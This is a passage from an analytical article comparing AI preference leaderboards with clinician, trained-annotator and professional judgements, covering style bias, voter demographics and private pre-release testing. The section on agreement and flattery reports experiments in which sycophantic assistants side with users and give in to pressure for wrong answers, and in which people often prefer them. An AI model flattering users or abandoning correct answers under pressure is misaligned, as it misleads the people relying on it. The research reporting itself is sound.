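Zhao and colleagues published both the council's score and a May 2024 Arena score for 19 of the 20 models, which allows a larger comparison than the human study. The council's judgements only stand in for people's here, though the 0.92 suggests they do so reasonably well. The council score is the percentage of contests a model would be expected to win against Qwen1.5 32B, whose own score is 50 by definition.

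| Model | Arena score | Arena place | Council score | Council place | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1,287 | 1 | 59.2 | 2 | 224 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,268 | 2 | 11.6 | 19 | 115 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1,256 | 3 | 57.5 | 3 | 221 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,248 | 4 | 50.1 | 5 | 228 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,246 | 5 | 26.9 | 17 | 173 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 1,208 | 6= | 50.6 | 4 | 228 |
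| Llama 3 70B | 1,208 | 6= | 45.1 | 8 | 224 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,201 | 8 | 42.5 | 9 | 226 |
| Command R+ | 1,189 | 9 | 35.6 | 12 | 222 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,178 | 10 | 38.6 | 11 | 234 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 1,164 | 11 | 65.6 | 1 | 233 |
| Mistral Large | 1,156 | 12 | 33.9 | 15 | 208 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,153 | 13 | 30.0 | 16 | 207 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 1,152 | 14 | 48.7 | 7 | 236 |
| Command R | 1,147 | 15 | 34.7 | 13 | 227 |
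| Qwen1.5 32B | 1,126 | 16 | 50.0 | 6 | 236 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1,114 | 17 | 34.4 | 14 | 233 |
| DBRX | 1,103 | 18 | 38.8 | 10 | 233 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,102 | 19 | 18.2 | 18 | 187 |

Over all 19 models, rho is 0.30, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.67. Much of the disagreement comes from Gemini 1.5 Pro. On Arena it would be expected to win 69% of votes against Qwen1.5 32B, but the council gave it 12%. Its replies averaged 115 words, less than half the limit, while those of its predecessor, Gemini 1.0 Pro, which finished fourth, averaged 228. The judges seem to have expected replies close to the limit, although the instructions asked how the model would respond "in a conversation", where a short reply is reasonable.

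Leaving out the three models in the table whose responses averaged fewer than 200 words raises rho to 0.56. The three Qwen models are the other main exception, each ranking at least seven places higher with the council than on Arena. Zhao and colleagues suspect that using a small Qwen model as the common opponent may have favoured the larger Qwen models. Leaving out the Qwen models as well raises rho to 0.83 among the remaining 13.

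Dropping cases that fit poorly after seeing the results almost always raises a correlation, so 0.83 overestimates how well Arena predicts emotional skill. The result still shows that most of the mismatch can come from two features of the set-up, reply length and choice of opponent, which have little to do with understanding people.

The human participants may also have disliked very short replies. When explaining their choices, they called the better reply emotionally intelligent 61% of the time, practical 55% and clear 53%, but praised its brevity only 16% of the time. They were also judging replies to someone else's problem, and Zhao and colleagues point out that the person with the problem is the best judge.

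### SocialArena: constructed scenes and trained voters

*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger vote on newer models. Its benchmark, SocialArena, from Alibaba and Tsinghua University, has 15 models, 5,702 scenes and 17,676 votes. Recruiting and training annotators cost $132,400, or about $7.50 a vote.

They built the scenes from combinations of six features:

- whether the model plays opposite a user or only among fictional characters
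- whether the scene has two people or a group
- how the people are related (close, unequal in rank, equals, trading partners or strangers)
- whether one side's gain is the other's loss, a conflict would hurt both, or both can gain
- which need is at stake, from food and safety up to self-fulfilment
- whether the setting is formal

The features have 2, 2, 5, 3, 5 and 2 possible values, which makes 600 combinations. A Qwen model turned the combinations into scenes. Each time, the researchers gave it ten keywords from a random chapter of an old book to make the plots more varied.

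In one scene, Alex meets Jamie, a former colleague, in a café. Alex left to start a company that has just raised money, while Jamie's department is losing staff. Jamie mentions answering emails at two in the morning, and the model must write Alex's reply. It could easily go wrong by boasting, pitying Jamie, or offering a job Jamie hasn't asked for.

Wang and colleagues excluded trivial disputes, such as where to order lunch, and very serious topics, including suicide, serious illness, abuse and major crimes. They made an exception for comforting someone who is anxious about something like a routine check-up. SocialArena therefore tests how models handle ordinary friction between people. Its results are not evidence of how models perform in conversations where a bad reply could do serious harm.

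Models write out the character's thoughts and then a reply of one to three sentences, which lets annotators assess three abilities. Role-playing means staying in character. Mental state reasoning means working out what the people in the scene feel, want, know and believe, and what they mean but don't say directly. Behavioural reasoning means choosing a suitable thing to say or do, and annotators judge it from the reply alone.

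The four voting options are much like Arena's, but the annotators follow rules that Arena does not give its visitors. A reply that misjudges someone's feelings or intentions loses to one that judges them correctly, even if it is better in other ways. Giving way to keep the peace counts as a fault if it will cause trouble later. A reply should also not sympathise with someone who has cheated or stolen, a rule that SAGE does not have. Annotators must explain every choice with details from the replies. At least three people judge each contest, the majority decides, and the researchers discard contests in which all three disagree.

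All three annotators agreed in 39% of contests, two agreed in 53%, and none agreed in 8%. Two annotators picked at random would agree about 57% of the time. Wang and colleagues compare their figures with a 25% baseline, which assumes random guessing among four equally likely options. That baseline is too low because annotators chose A or B in 83% of votes. Voters who guessed with the annotators' actual frequencies would agree about 36% of the time. The training and rules produced moderate agreement, but a good deal of personal taste remained.

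Length had almost no effect on these votes. The winning answer was the longer one in only 51% of comparisons, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the short outputs and the detailed criteria. So whether voters favour longer answers depends on what they are comparing and what they have been asked to look for.

### The ranking, and how it changes with the scene

OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 led with similar scores. Three smaller models, Qwen3 32B, gpt-oss-20b and OLMo 3.1 32B Think, scored lowest. Alibaba had an interest in the outcome, and one of its models wrote the scenes, which might suit other models from the same family. Hiding the models' names reduces the problem of Alibaba's interest but not any advantage from the scenes. Still, the Qwen models' results varied, with Qwen3.5 397B far behind Qwen3 Max.

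Wang and colleagues infer from such gaps that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal to problem-solving abilities". They cite two pairs of models with comparable results in science, coding and agent tasks but very different SocialArena scores: the two Qwen models just mentioned, and GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GLM-5 well behind. These pairs show that models with similar problem-solving results can differ in social intelligence, but two pairs are too few to show that the abilities are unrelated across all 15 models, and the small models' last-place results suggest some relation. Wang and colleagues compare SocialArena with benchmarks that have answer keys, not with Arena, so it adds no correlation to those in the earlier sections.

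Wang and colleagues ranked the models separately for each kind of scene, including conflicts, friendships, romance, families, strangers, bosses and subordinates, and role-playing games. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so if two rankings agree on 84 and disagree on 21, tau is (84 − 21)/105, or 0.6.

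The differences between the rankings for the seven categories listed above are probably real, and not just a result of each category having fewer votes. The researchers randomly split the data for each kind of scene into two halves and ranked the models on both. For these seven categories, the rankings from the two halves agreed well, while rankings for different categories agreed poorly. Workplace, business and neighbour scenes were exceptions. Many of them also involve a conflict, so their rankings were close to the one for conflicts.

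The ranking changed with the scenes even though the annotator pool, the rules and the four voting options stayed the same, so the change came from the questions and not the voting method. Arena's single general score therefore couldn't match all three rankings for romance, family and conflict, even if every visitor had the annotators' training. The agreement between halves also shows that pairwise votes can produce a repeatable ranking of social skill within one kind of situation. A company building a game might need a different model from one building a tool for family disputes, and Wang and colleagues advise consulting the ranking for the relevant kind of scene.

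We can't tell how much of any mismatch comes from Arena's public, because neither study had both its own voters and Arena's visitors judge the same answers. Both studies are also limited, like most Arena votes, by having people judge a single reply. Wang and colleagues chose this format to save money, but their annotators' critiques often concern whether a reply would repair a relationship or settle a problem, which can't be seen in one turn.

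Wang and colleagues also concluded from the critiques that models understand people better than they act on that understanding. A language model sorted the annotators' comments into 100 criteria, 60 of them about behaviour. Six of the ten most frequent criteria were about behaviour, which is what we'd expect if annotators raised every kind of criterion equally often. The better evidence is that comments on reasoning and behaviour were mostly negative, while those on staying in character were fairly balanced between praise and criticism.

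### Model judges compared with people

Human votes are expensive, so Wang and colleagues tested whether language models could replace the annotators. Three experts agreed on labels for 152 contests, and four models judged the same contests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 matched the experts' label 45% of the time, GPT-5.4 44% and Qwen3 Max 43%. With 152 contests, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so these differences are too small to rank the models. Human annotators matched the experts 84% of the time.

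In the main set of votes, 43.6% were for B. If the experts' labels were split the same way, a judge that always answered "B" would have done about as well as any of the four models. The models' written reasons matched the experts' even less often than their answers did, in 16 to 25% of cases, compared with 76% for the annotators.

Differences in instructions may explain part of the gap. Annotators received detailed guidelines, worked examples and, if their work fell short, further training. The prompt for the model judges was much shorter. It explained the standards through one example, an argument between a couple, and left out the rule about long-term interests and the penalty for invented facts. A model that received the full guidelines might match the experts more often.

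A model judge that often disagrees with people on single contests may still rank the models correctly. In the 2024 study, the council's choices matched individual participants' only 52 to 54% of the time, yet its ranking correlated at 0.92 with theirs. Errors that affect all models equally tend to cancel out over hundreds of contests, but a consistent bias towards one model's style does not. Wang and colleagues didn't use the four judges to rank the 15 models, so their test can't show which kind of error these judges make.

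## Medical and other professional work judged by practitioners

The SocialArena annotators had to learn from the researchers what counts as a good reply. Doctors and lawyers already have standards for work in their field, and may notice a wrong dose or an invented court case that most Arena visitors would miss. If practitioners prefer much the same models as the public, a buyer can use the general ranking for professional work too.

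### Clinicians voting on their own questions

MedArena, a website run by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, uses Arena's method but admits only clinicians, who vote on answers to their own questions. Clinicians in the United States sign in with their national provider number or through Doximity, a professional network that checks their licences. Those in other countries submit credentials that nobody verifies. Wu, Wu and colleagues (*MedArena*, 2026) analysed 1,571 votes that 357 clinicians cast on 12 models between March and November 2025. Most of the voters were physicians, and 62% had at least five years of licensed practice.

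About a third of the questions asked for medical facts, which is what multiple-choice exams mostly test. Another third were about treatment, such as which oral antibiotics to give a pneumonia patient on discharge. Clinicians also asked for diagnoses, an explanation of a motor neurone disease prognosis in simple terms for a family, and an appeal letter to an insurer. About a fifth of the conversations had more than one turn.

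The table gives the published ratings for ten models. The last column shows where six of them placed in Arena's general ranking of 22 November 2026.

| Model | MedArena rating | 95% interval | Arena place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,128 | 1,093–1,173 | |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 1,103 | 1,074–1,138 | |
| Perplexity's Llama 3.1 Sonar | 1,021 | 983–1,064 | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,007 | 959–1,056 | 217 |
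| o3-mini | 992 | 955–1,040 | 231 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 989 | 939–1,041 | 274 |
| o1 | 981 | 934–1,033 | 168 |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 952 | 899–1,008 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 865 | 812–921 | 204 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 792 | 541–943 | 286 |

Six models are too few for a useful correlation, but some of them rank differently on Arena and MedArena. OpenAI's o1 ranks highest of the six on Arena but only fourth among them on MedArena, though its interval overlaps those of the three models above it. The difference is clearer for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ranks 70 places above Llama 3.3 70B on Arena but scores 124 points below it on MedArena. If MedArena's ratings use Arena's scale, clinicians would choose Llama over Claude about two times out of three.

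The two rankings also agree in places. Gemini 1.5 Flash is last of the six on both. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the Arena in spring 2025 and, according to Wu and colleagues, came second with clinicians. Their main table omits it, apparently because it had too few votes.

Most of the votes are older than the November date suggests. Stanford HAI's *MedArena* (2025) reported more than 1,200 votes by 23 April, so over three quarters of the total came in the site's first two months. The rankings by specialty are based on very little data. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro led in neurology with 8 wins in 13 contests, which is consistent with a true win rate from about 32% to 86%.

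### How closely the clinicians read

Wu and colleagues write that most Arena visitors spend a few seconds on a vote, while clinicians spent 2.5 minutes on average. But the clinicians' median was only 55 seconds. The typical preferred answer had 4,386 characters and the typical rejected one 3,804. Together that is about 1,300 words, or five to six minutes of ordinary reading, and only about one vote in ten took that long. An experienced doctor can skim for the point that matters, but the clinicians can't have checked both answers line by line before most of these votes.

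Clinicians gave a written reason for 153 of their votes. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, a fifth concerned accuracy and clinical validity, and a tenth concerned references. Some voters caught serious errors. One rejected both answers about a microscope image because both were wrong about what it showed, and one answer identified brain tissue as liver.

Formatting also affected the votes. If the statistical model is right, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival would win about 65% of otherwise even contests. Lists made an answer less likely to win. Length made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for other features of style.

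Wu and colleagues conclude that style doesn't significantly change the rankings, because ratings with and without the style adjustment have a correlation of 0.96. That is true of the list as a whole, but the adjustment changes the order at the top. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking falls from first to third, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's deficit against Llama 3.3 70B shrinks from about 120 points to 63, which is within the margin of error. So roughly half of the clearest disagreement with Arena seems to come from how Claude's answers looked rather than their medical content.

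### Arena's expert and occupational rankings

Unlike MedArena, which has few voters but can check who they are, Arena has millions of votes and doesn't check anyone's profession. In November 2025 it introduced an Expert ranking and rankings for eight occupational fields, including medicine and law. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, a language model judges whether each request shows the reasoning or knowledge of an expert, and puts about 5.5% of requests in the Expert group. Arena's help page is therefore misleading when it describes these requests as the work of "expert contributors". Another language model sorts requests into occupational fields.

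One of the Expert examples asks for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and how it proves that Nash equilibria exist. An economist or a student might ask that, so the Expert ranking shows which models visitors prefer on difficult, specialised questions, whether or not those visitors are experts.

The harder questions separate the leading models more than ordinary ones do. LMArena found that the scores of the top 30 models spanned 84 points on Expert requests, compared with an average of 56 in equally large random samples of ordinary votes. By the Arena formula, the first model would expect 62% of the votes against the thirtieth on Expert requests and 58% in the ordinary samples. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, which uses data from 1 December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had 1,460 points in general and Grok 4.1 had 1,465, so voters barely distinguished them. On Expert requests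 Claude had 1,545 and Grok 1,440, so Claude could expect 65% of the votes.

LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* allows a broader comparison. In a snapshot from about the start of 2026, rho between the general and Expert rankings is 0.63 for the top 20 models (interval 0.25 to 0.84). GPT-5.2 with high effort is 16th in the general ranking but 5th in the Expert one, while GPT-4.5 Preview falls from 15th to 45th and ChatGPT-4o from 18th to 50th. Rho is 0.98 for a sample of 24 models drawn by taking every tenth model from the whole list and skipping those without an Expert rank. The general ranking is therefore an excellent guide to the Expert ranking for comparing a leading model with one from 2023, but only a moderate guide among the leaders.

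Reasoning models tend to score higher on Expert requests than in general. LMArena reports that the median reasoning model gained 15 points and the median of the other models lost 9. There are large exceptions, including the biggest gain, 85 points, which was by Claude Opus 4.5 without thinking.

Arena's general ranking predicts its ranking for software and IT well. The software ranking, dated 22 November 2026, is based on 3.09 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads it by one point over Gemini 4 Argon, and also leads the general ranking. Eleven models are in the top fifteen of both lists, and their ranks correlate at rho = 0.87. Choosing models that did well on both lists inflates the correlation, but 20 mostly older models between 20th and 101st place in the general ranking give a similar result (rho = 0.89, interval 0.73 to 0.96).

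The general and software rankings agree partly because software requests supply a third of the votes in the general ranking. The remaining differences could still matter to a buyer. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, are in the software top fifteen, but no OpenAI model is in the general top fifteen. Gemini 2.5 Pro is 95th in the general ranking and 132nd for software.

LMArena reported in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored highly in medicine, Claude models led in software and mathematics, and Gemini 2.5 Pro excelled in writing and science. GPT-4o's high score in medicine is consistent with MedArena, where clinicians' preferences placed it third, behind two Gemini models. However, MedArena used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the version that scored highly on LMArena was probably the later one. LMArena names no leader for law.

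To fix these rankings, a leaderboard would need to select requests by subject as well as record voters' professions. In September 2025, Scale AI, which sells data for training models, launched a rival to LMArena that ranks models by voters' profession, region and age, as Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reported. Scale Labs examined these professionals' requests for knowledge and found that only 34.5% of those from healthcare workers were about health, and 32.8% of those from legal workers were about law. A ranking based on all of the lawyers' requests could easily reflect which models they prefer for other subjects, such as cooking and travel.

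### Professionals comparing models with human work

Most jobs involve much more than the kind of answer a chatbot gives, and OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests models on whole pieces of work, such as documents, slides, diagrams or spreadsheets. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy, and are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. Other experts compare the model's work with a human professional's. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks.

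GDPval compares models with human work, which gives it a fixed reference point that Arena lacks. CoinGeek reports that in the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47% of its comparisons and GPT-5 38.8%. Experts preferred the human's work in slightly over half of the comparisons with Claude, the best model. If each of the 220 tasks counted once, the margin of error on the difference between Claude and GPT-5 would be about 9 percentage points, slightly more than the difference itself.

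The table lists the seven models in GDPval's order, with their places on Arena in the snapshot from the start of 2026.

| Model | GDPval place | Arena general | Arena Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking / not) | 1 | 12 / 14 | 11 / 17 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 2 | 21 | 19 |
| o3 | 3 | 23 | 25 |
| o4-mini | 4 | 70 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Grok 4 | 6 | 51 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 18 | 50 |

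LMArena describes its Expert ranking as largely consistent with GDPval. This holds for the five models in its main comparison, except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Arena's voters rank higher than GDPval's professionals do. LMArena left o3 and o4-mini out of that comparison because OpenAI had run them with more reasoning effort than Arena uses. That is a fair reason, but it also removes a disagreement between the rankings, since o4-mini comes fourth of the seven models on GDPval and last on the Expert ranking.

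The general ranking matches the GDPval results less closely. Of the seven models, Gemini 2.5 Pro is highest in the general ranking but came fifth on GDPval. GPT-4o is third in the general ranking and last on GDPval, but the table gives the Arena places of its March 2025 version. The May and August 2024 versions were 114th and 126th in the general ranking, so if OpenAI tested an older version, most of the disagreement for GPT-4o disappears.

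Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes more recent results in its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*. It runs the 220 public tasks itself, gives the models a command line and a web browser, and turns blind comparisons between their outputs into ratings like Arena's. These results are weaker evidence about what practitioners think, because the judgements don't come from OpenAI's panel of professionals and they compare models with each other instead of with a human.

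Claude Opus 5.5 leads the latest version of Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA* leaderboard (v2.1) with 1,866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder with 1,857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Margins of error in June 2026 were about 30 points, so the three are effectively level. Muse Wonder and Claude Opus 5.5 are fourth and fifth, respectively, in Arena's general ranking, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is not in its top fifteen. Google's Gemini 4 models hold Arena's first three places, but none is in the GDPval-AA top three. A buyer who chose the Arena leader for office work might well do fine, but would miss a model that appears to be among the best at it.

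### Whether practitioners prefer correct answers

Even voters who recognise every mistake can rank a less accurate model higher. Suppose model X answers correctly 95% of the time and model Y 90%, and their errors are unrelated. Doctors who spot every error will choose X when only Y is wrong, which happens in 9.5% of contests (0.95 × 0.10), and Y when only X is wrong, which happens in 4.5%. In the other 86%, both are right or both are wrong, so the vote depends on something else, such as layout. If doctors prefer Y's clearer layout in 60% of those contests, X wins about 44% of all contests (9.5 + 0.4 × 86), and Y ranks higher despite making twice as many errors.

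A much smaller preference for Y's presentation, 53 to 47, would also hide the difference by leaving the two models tied. This problem gets worse as models improve, because errors then decide fewer comparisons. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the further risk that clinicians will miss an error in a persuasive answer.

GDPval's first results may show the same effect among professionals. According to OpenAI's account, reported by The Decoder, Claude stood out for appearance and formatting, while GPT-5 led in expertise and accuracy. Claude had the higher overall score. This doesn't prove that the experts chose badly, since a well-made slide deck is part of many jobs and the gap between the models was within the margin of error. But a hospital or law firm that cares mainly about accuracy could reasonably choose GPT-5 based on the same data.

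There is also evidence that preference correlates with correctness across a wide range of models. Wizwand's *General Preference Pairwise on LMArena Med*, an entry on a site that collects benchmark results, compares Arena's medical ranking with models' results on a test. For 36 models in September 2025, Kendall's tau was 0.57 with test rankings based on accuracy and 0.59 with rankings based on item response theory, which accounts for differences in question difficulty. A tau of 0.57 means that the two rankings agree on about 78% of pairs, and it corresponds to a rho of roughly 0.76, about the same as SAGE's with Arena.

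That result is encouraging for anyone using Arena's medical ranking to shortlist models. It is less helpful for choosing among them, because the rankings order more than a fifth of model pairs differently. The listing also gives too little detail to judge how demanding the questions were, and answering exam questions correctly is only part of giving a doctor safe advice.

Medical tests that grade free-form answers may favour some of the same qualities as leaderboard voters. *Nature Medicine* published a comparison in which general models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, did better than OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products made for doctors. Kucharski recounts in *Benchmark bickering* that OpenEvidence objected that the models might have seen the test questions in training, and that HealthBench, an OpenAI test used in the study, scores answers largely on subjective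 points of style. The chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer, which owns UpToDate, said that the study had confused clinical quality with "complete-sounding answers", according to The Medical Republic's *Ouch*.

Both companies have an interest in rejecting the result, and their complaint about the test isn't evidence that their products are more accurate. But if they are right about HealthBench, a high correlation between it and Arena would be hard to interpret. The two rankings could agree because good models give correct answers, or because Arena's voters and HealthBench's graders both reward answers that sound thorough.

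Voters' preferences and clinical safety can differ most clearly when a model refuses to answer. Wolters Kluwer's officer argued that UpToDate's refusal to answer risky or underspecified questions may be the safer behaviour. A clinician who asks about a dose without giving the patient's kidney function should perhaps be asked for it first. That cautious reply could easily lose a blind vote to one that confidently gives a dose, even when the dose is wrong for that patient.

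## Who votes, what they reward, and how companies prepare for the vote

If a cautious reply can lose a blind vote to a confident one, a ranking depends on voters' tastes as well as models' abilities. Anyone who visits Arena's site can vote, and Arena says little about who its voters are. Their requests give some clues. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes the users as leaning towards software developers, and reports that one published sample of 33,000 requests had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. The mix also changes, with the share of requests in languages other than English rising from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025.

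Scale AI does record who votes on SEAL Showdown, its rival to Arena. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives the voters' median age as 31 and reports that 89% have a college degree. If Arena's voters are similar, its general ranking mostly reflects the tastes of young, educated adults and may be a poor guide to choosing a model for people who are old, ill or in distress.

### Whether frequent voters agree with the ranking

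An average can also hide disagreement among voters. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) compared Arena's overall ranking with individual users' rankings, using votes from the site's first three months that LMArena released in 2023. Only 115 of the 13,383 users had cast at least 25 votes. The researchers fitted the Bradley-Terry model separately to each of these 115 users' votes, leaving out models the user had not seen.

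The rank correlation (rho) between a user's own ranking and the overall ranking averaged 0.04. Individual users' correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.75, and 66 of the 115 were below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single global leaderboard is "actively misleading for model selection".

That would be a serious problem for Arena, but the personal rankings rest on very few votes. The users averaged 59 queries each. With 20 models and two in each contest, each model appeared in about six contests per user. For evenly matched models, the standard error of an Arena score is roughly 348/√n points, where n is the number of contests. With six contests, the standard error is about 140 points and the 95% margin of error is about ±280. For the 4,273 votes behind Arena's leader in mid-November 2026, the same formula gives a margin of ±10, which matches the one Arena published.

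Suppose all the users had identical tastes, and the 20 models' true scores had a standard deviation of 100 points. The reliability of a ranking from 59 votes would be 100²/(100² + 140²), or about 0.34. Rho between a personal ranking and the overall one would then average only about 0.58, the square root of the reliability, and about 0.41 for a user with the minimum of 25 votes.

A small number of votes could therefore explain a fall in rho from 1 to about 0.5, but not to 0.04. However, Gârbacea and colleagues also ranked the models using Elo, Arena's original rating system, and got an average rho of 0.43, which isn't far below the 0.5 or so that identical tastes would produce with so few votes.

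Both methods used the same votes, so differences in taste can't explain why one gives 0.43 and the other 0.04. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo smooths personal preferences towards the aggregate, while Bradley-Terry captures them. But each personal Elo ranking used only one user's votes, so it had no information about the aggregate.

A more likely explanation is that the Bradley-Terry model gives unreliable scores with so few votes. If a model loses all its contests, no finite score fits best, because a lower score always fits slightly better. The same problem arises when one group of models wins every contest against the rest. Software will still report a score, but that score depends on the software's settings. Even this shouldn't remove nearly all the agreement found with Elo, so the way the software handled missing pairs may also have contributed.

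People's tastes surely differ to some extent, but this study can't show how much. A better test would split each user's votes into two halves and check whether the two rankings agree, as the SocialArena researchers did for different kinds of scene. Gârbacea and colleagues found that a user's topics and writing style helped predict their personal scores. But they tested these predictions on only 18 users, the same 18 they had used to choose the design of their prediction models, which makes the result look better than it would be on new users.

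### Length and formatting

It's easier to measure what voters have in common. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which estimates how much an answer's length and formatting contribute to winning and removes that contribution from the models' scores. For each contest, the researchers calculated the relative difference in length:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

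Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by −0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by −0.33. The researchers applied the same measure to the numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. They then added these differences as extra terms in the Bradley-Terry model, so that it could attribute a win partly to the language model and partly to the style of its answer.

Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with at most 0.031 for any kind of formatting. In an otherwise even contest, an answer whose relative length is one standard deviation greater would win about 56% of the votes, the share expected from a 43-point Arena lead.

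The table shows how some models' ranks changed in August 2024. Models could share a rank at that time.

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

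Across all 20 models LMSYS listed, the correlation (rho) between the original and fully adjusted rankings is 0.76, or 0.86 without Grok-2 mini. Style control therefore largely preserved the order but moved two small, cheap models from near the top to well down the list. A buyer who picked GPT-4o mini over Claude 3 Opus because of its rank would have been relying partly on the layout of its answers.

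Style control is now the usual method for Arena's text scores. Arena made an exception for its search leaderboard in August 2025 because style had different effects there.

The adjustment can remove too much or too little. LMSYS acknowledges that a longer answer may be better, for example because it explains its reasoning, in which case the adjustment takes away credit the model deserved. The adjustment also leaves in the effect of any stylistic feature that the researchers didn't measure.

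LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in April 2025, added emojis and tone. It used a language model to label the tone of each answer from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But models that write cheerfully may also be better models, and once the analysis accounted for this, tone mattered much less than length. Emojis made almost no difference. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a model to insult them for fun.

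Scale AI found that voters on its own leaderboard strongly preferred longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Answers that took longer to load also did better, perhaps because people assume that a slow model is thinking harder. Controlling for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. But SocialArena's trained annotators, who compared replies of one to three sentences using detailed criteria, hardly favoured the longer reply. Voters may therefore favour length most when they have no instructions and no time to read everything.

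A preference for longer answers could mislead buyers in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, found that preferred answers were systematically longer than rejected ones, but not necessarily better on the criteria most important for safety. Models that did better in pairwise preference tended to do worse on those criteria, for both short and long case descriptions.

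### Agreement and flattery

Style control does not adjust for whether an answer agrees with the voter. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters people or sides with them whether or not they are right. Several recent experiments tested whether people prefer such models.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most like an Arena vote. Five hundred people had short conversations with three unlabelled assistants and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. One assistant affirmed their views, another stayed neutral, and the third challenged them. All three had the same instructions about tone and formatting. People chose the affirming assistant 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected from random choice.

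People who chose the affirming assistant were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the affirming assistant scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for making people feel confident about what to do next, but not significantly higher for practical advice.

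Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who used the affirming assistant felt more understood by it than those who used the neutral one, but were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. It still matters for choosing an emotional-support model, because neither a vote cast straight after a reply nor a final emotion score on SAGE can reflect an effect that takes weeks to appear.

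*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found a smaller preference for sycophantic answers. Participants rated them about 9% higher in quality than other answers, both in hypothetical situations and in live conversations.

However, more flattery doesn't always bring higher ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared GPT-5.4 mini without special instructions to three versions instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be extremely sycophantic. They first measured how often each version stayed correct when a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the version without special instructions 60%, and the extremely sycophantic version 9%.

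About 400 people then each used one version, either to discuss policy questions such as a four-day week or to get comments on an email they had written. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But the two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark. The quality of the finished emails, as graded by a language model, did not clearly differ between versions.

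If Arena's voters react in the same way, a developer would gain little by making an ordinary chatbot more flattering, but could lose votes by making it less likely to give in to users. The study had only about 50 people per version in each task, so it could have missed small benefits from flattery. Participants were discussing opinions and emails, so they had little chance to notice factual errors. Someone checking a tax rule might be less forgiving of a model that gives in.

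None of these experiments changed how confident an answer sounded without also changing how much it agreed with the user, so they can't show whether Arena's voters favour a confident tone in itself.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Companies can learn what voters like before releasing a model, because Arena privately shows them the scores of the versions they test under codenames. By late April 2025, LMArena had run more than 300 such tests.

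*The Leaderboard Illusion*, published that month, reported that companies used this option unevenly. The study came from several universities and the AI company Cohere, which has an interest in the matter because it competes with the companies the study criticises and has its own models on Arena. Between January and March 2025, the researchers found 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4 (43 including those on Arena's image-understanding leaderboard), 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. These counts are approximate because the researchers identified the versions by asking each one which company had made it.

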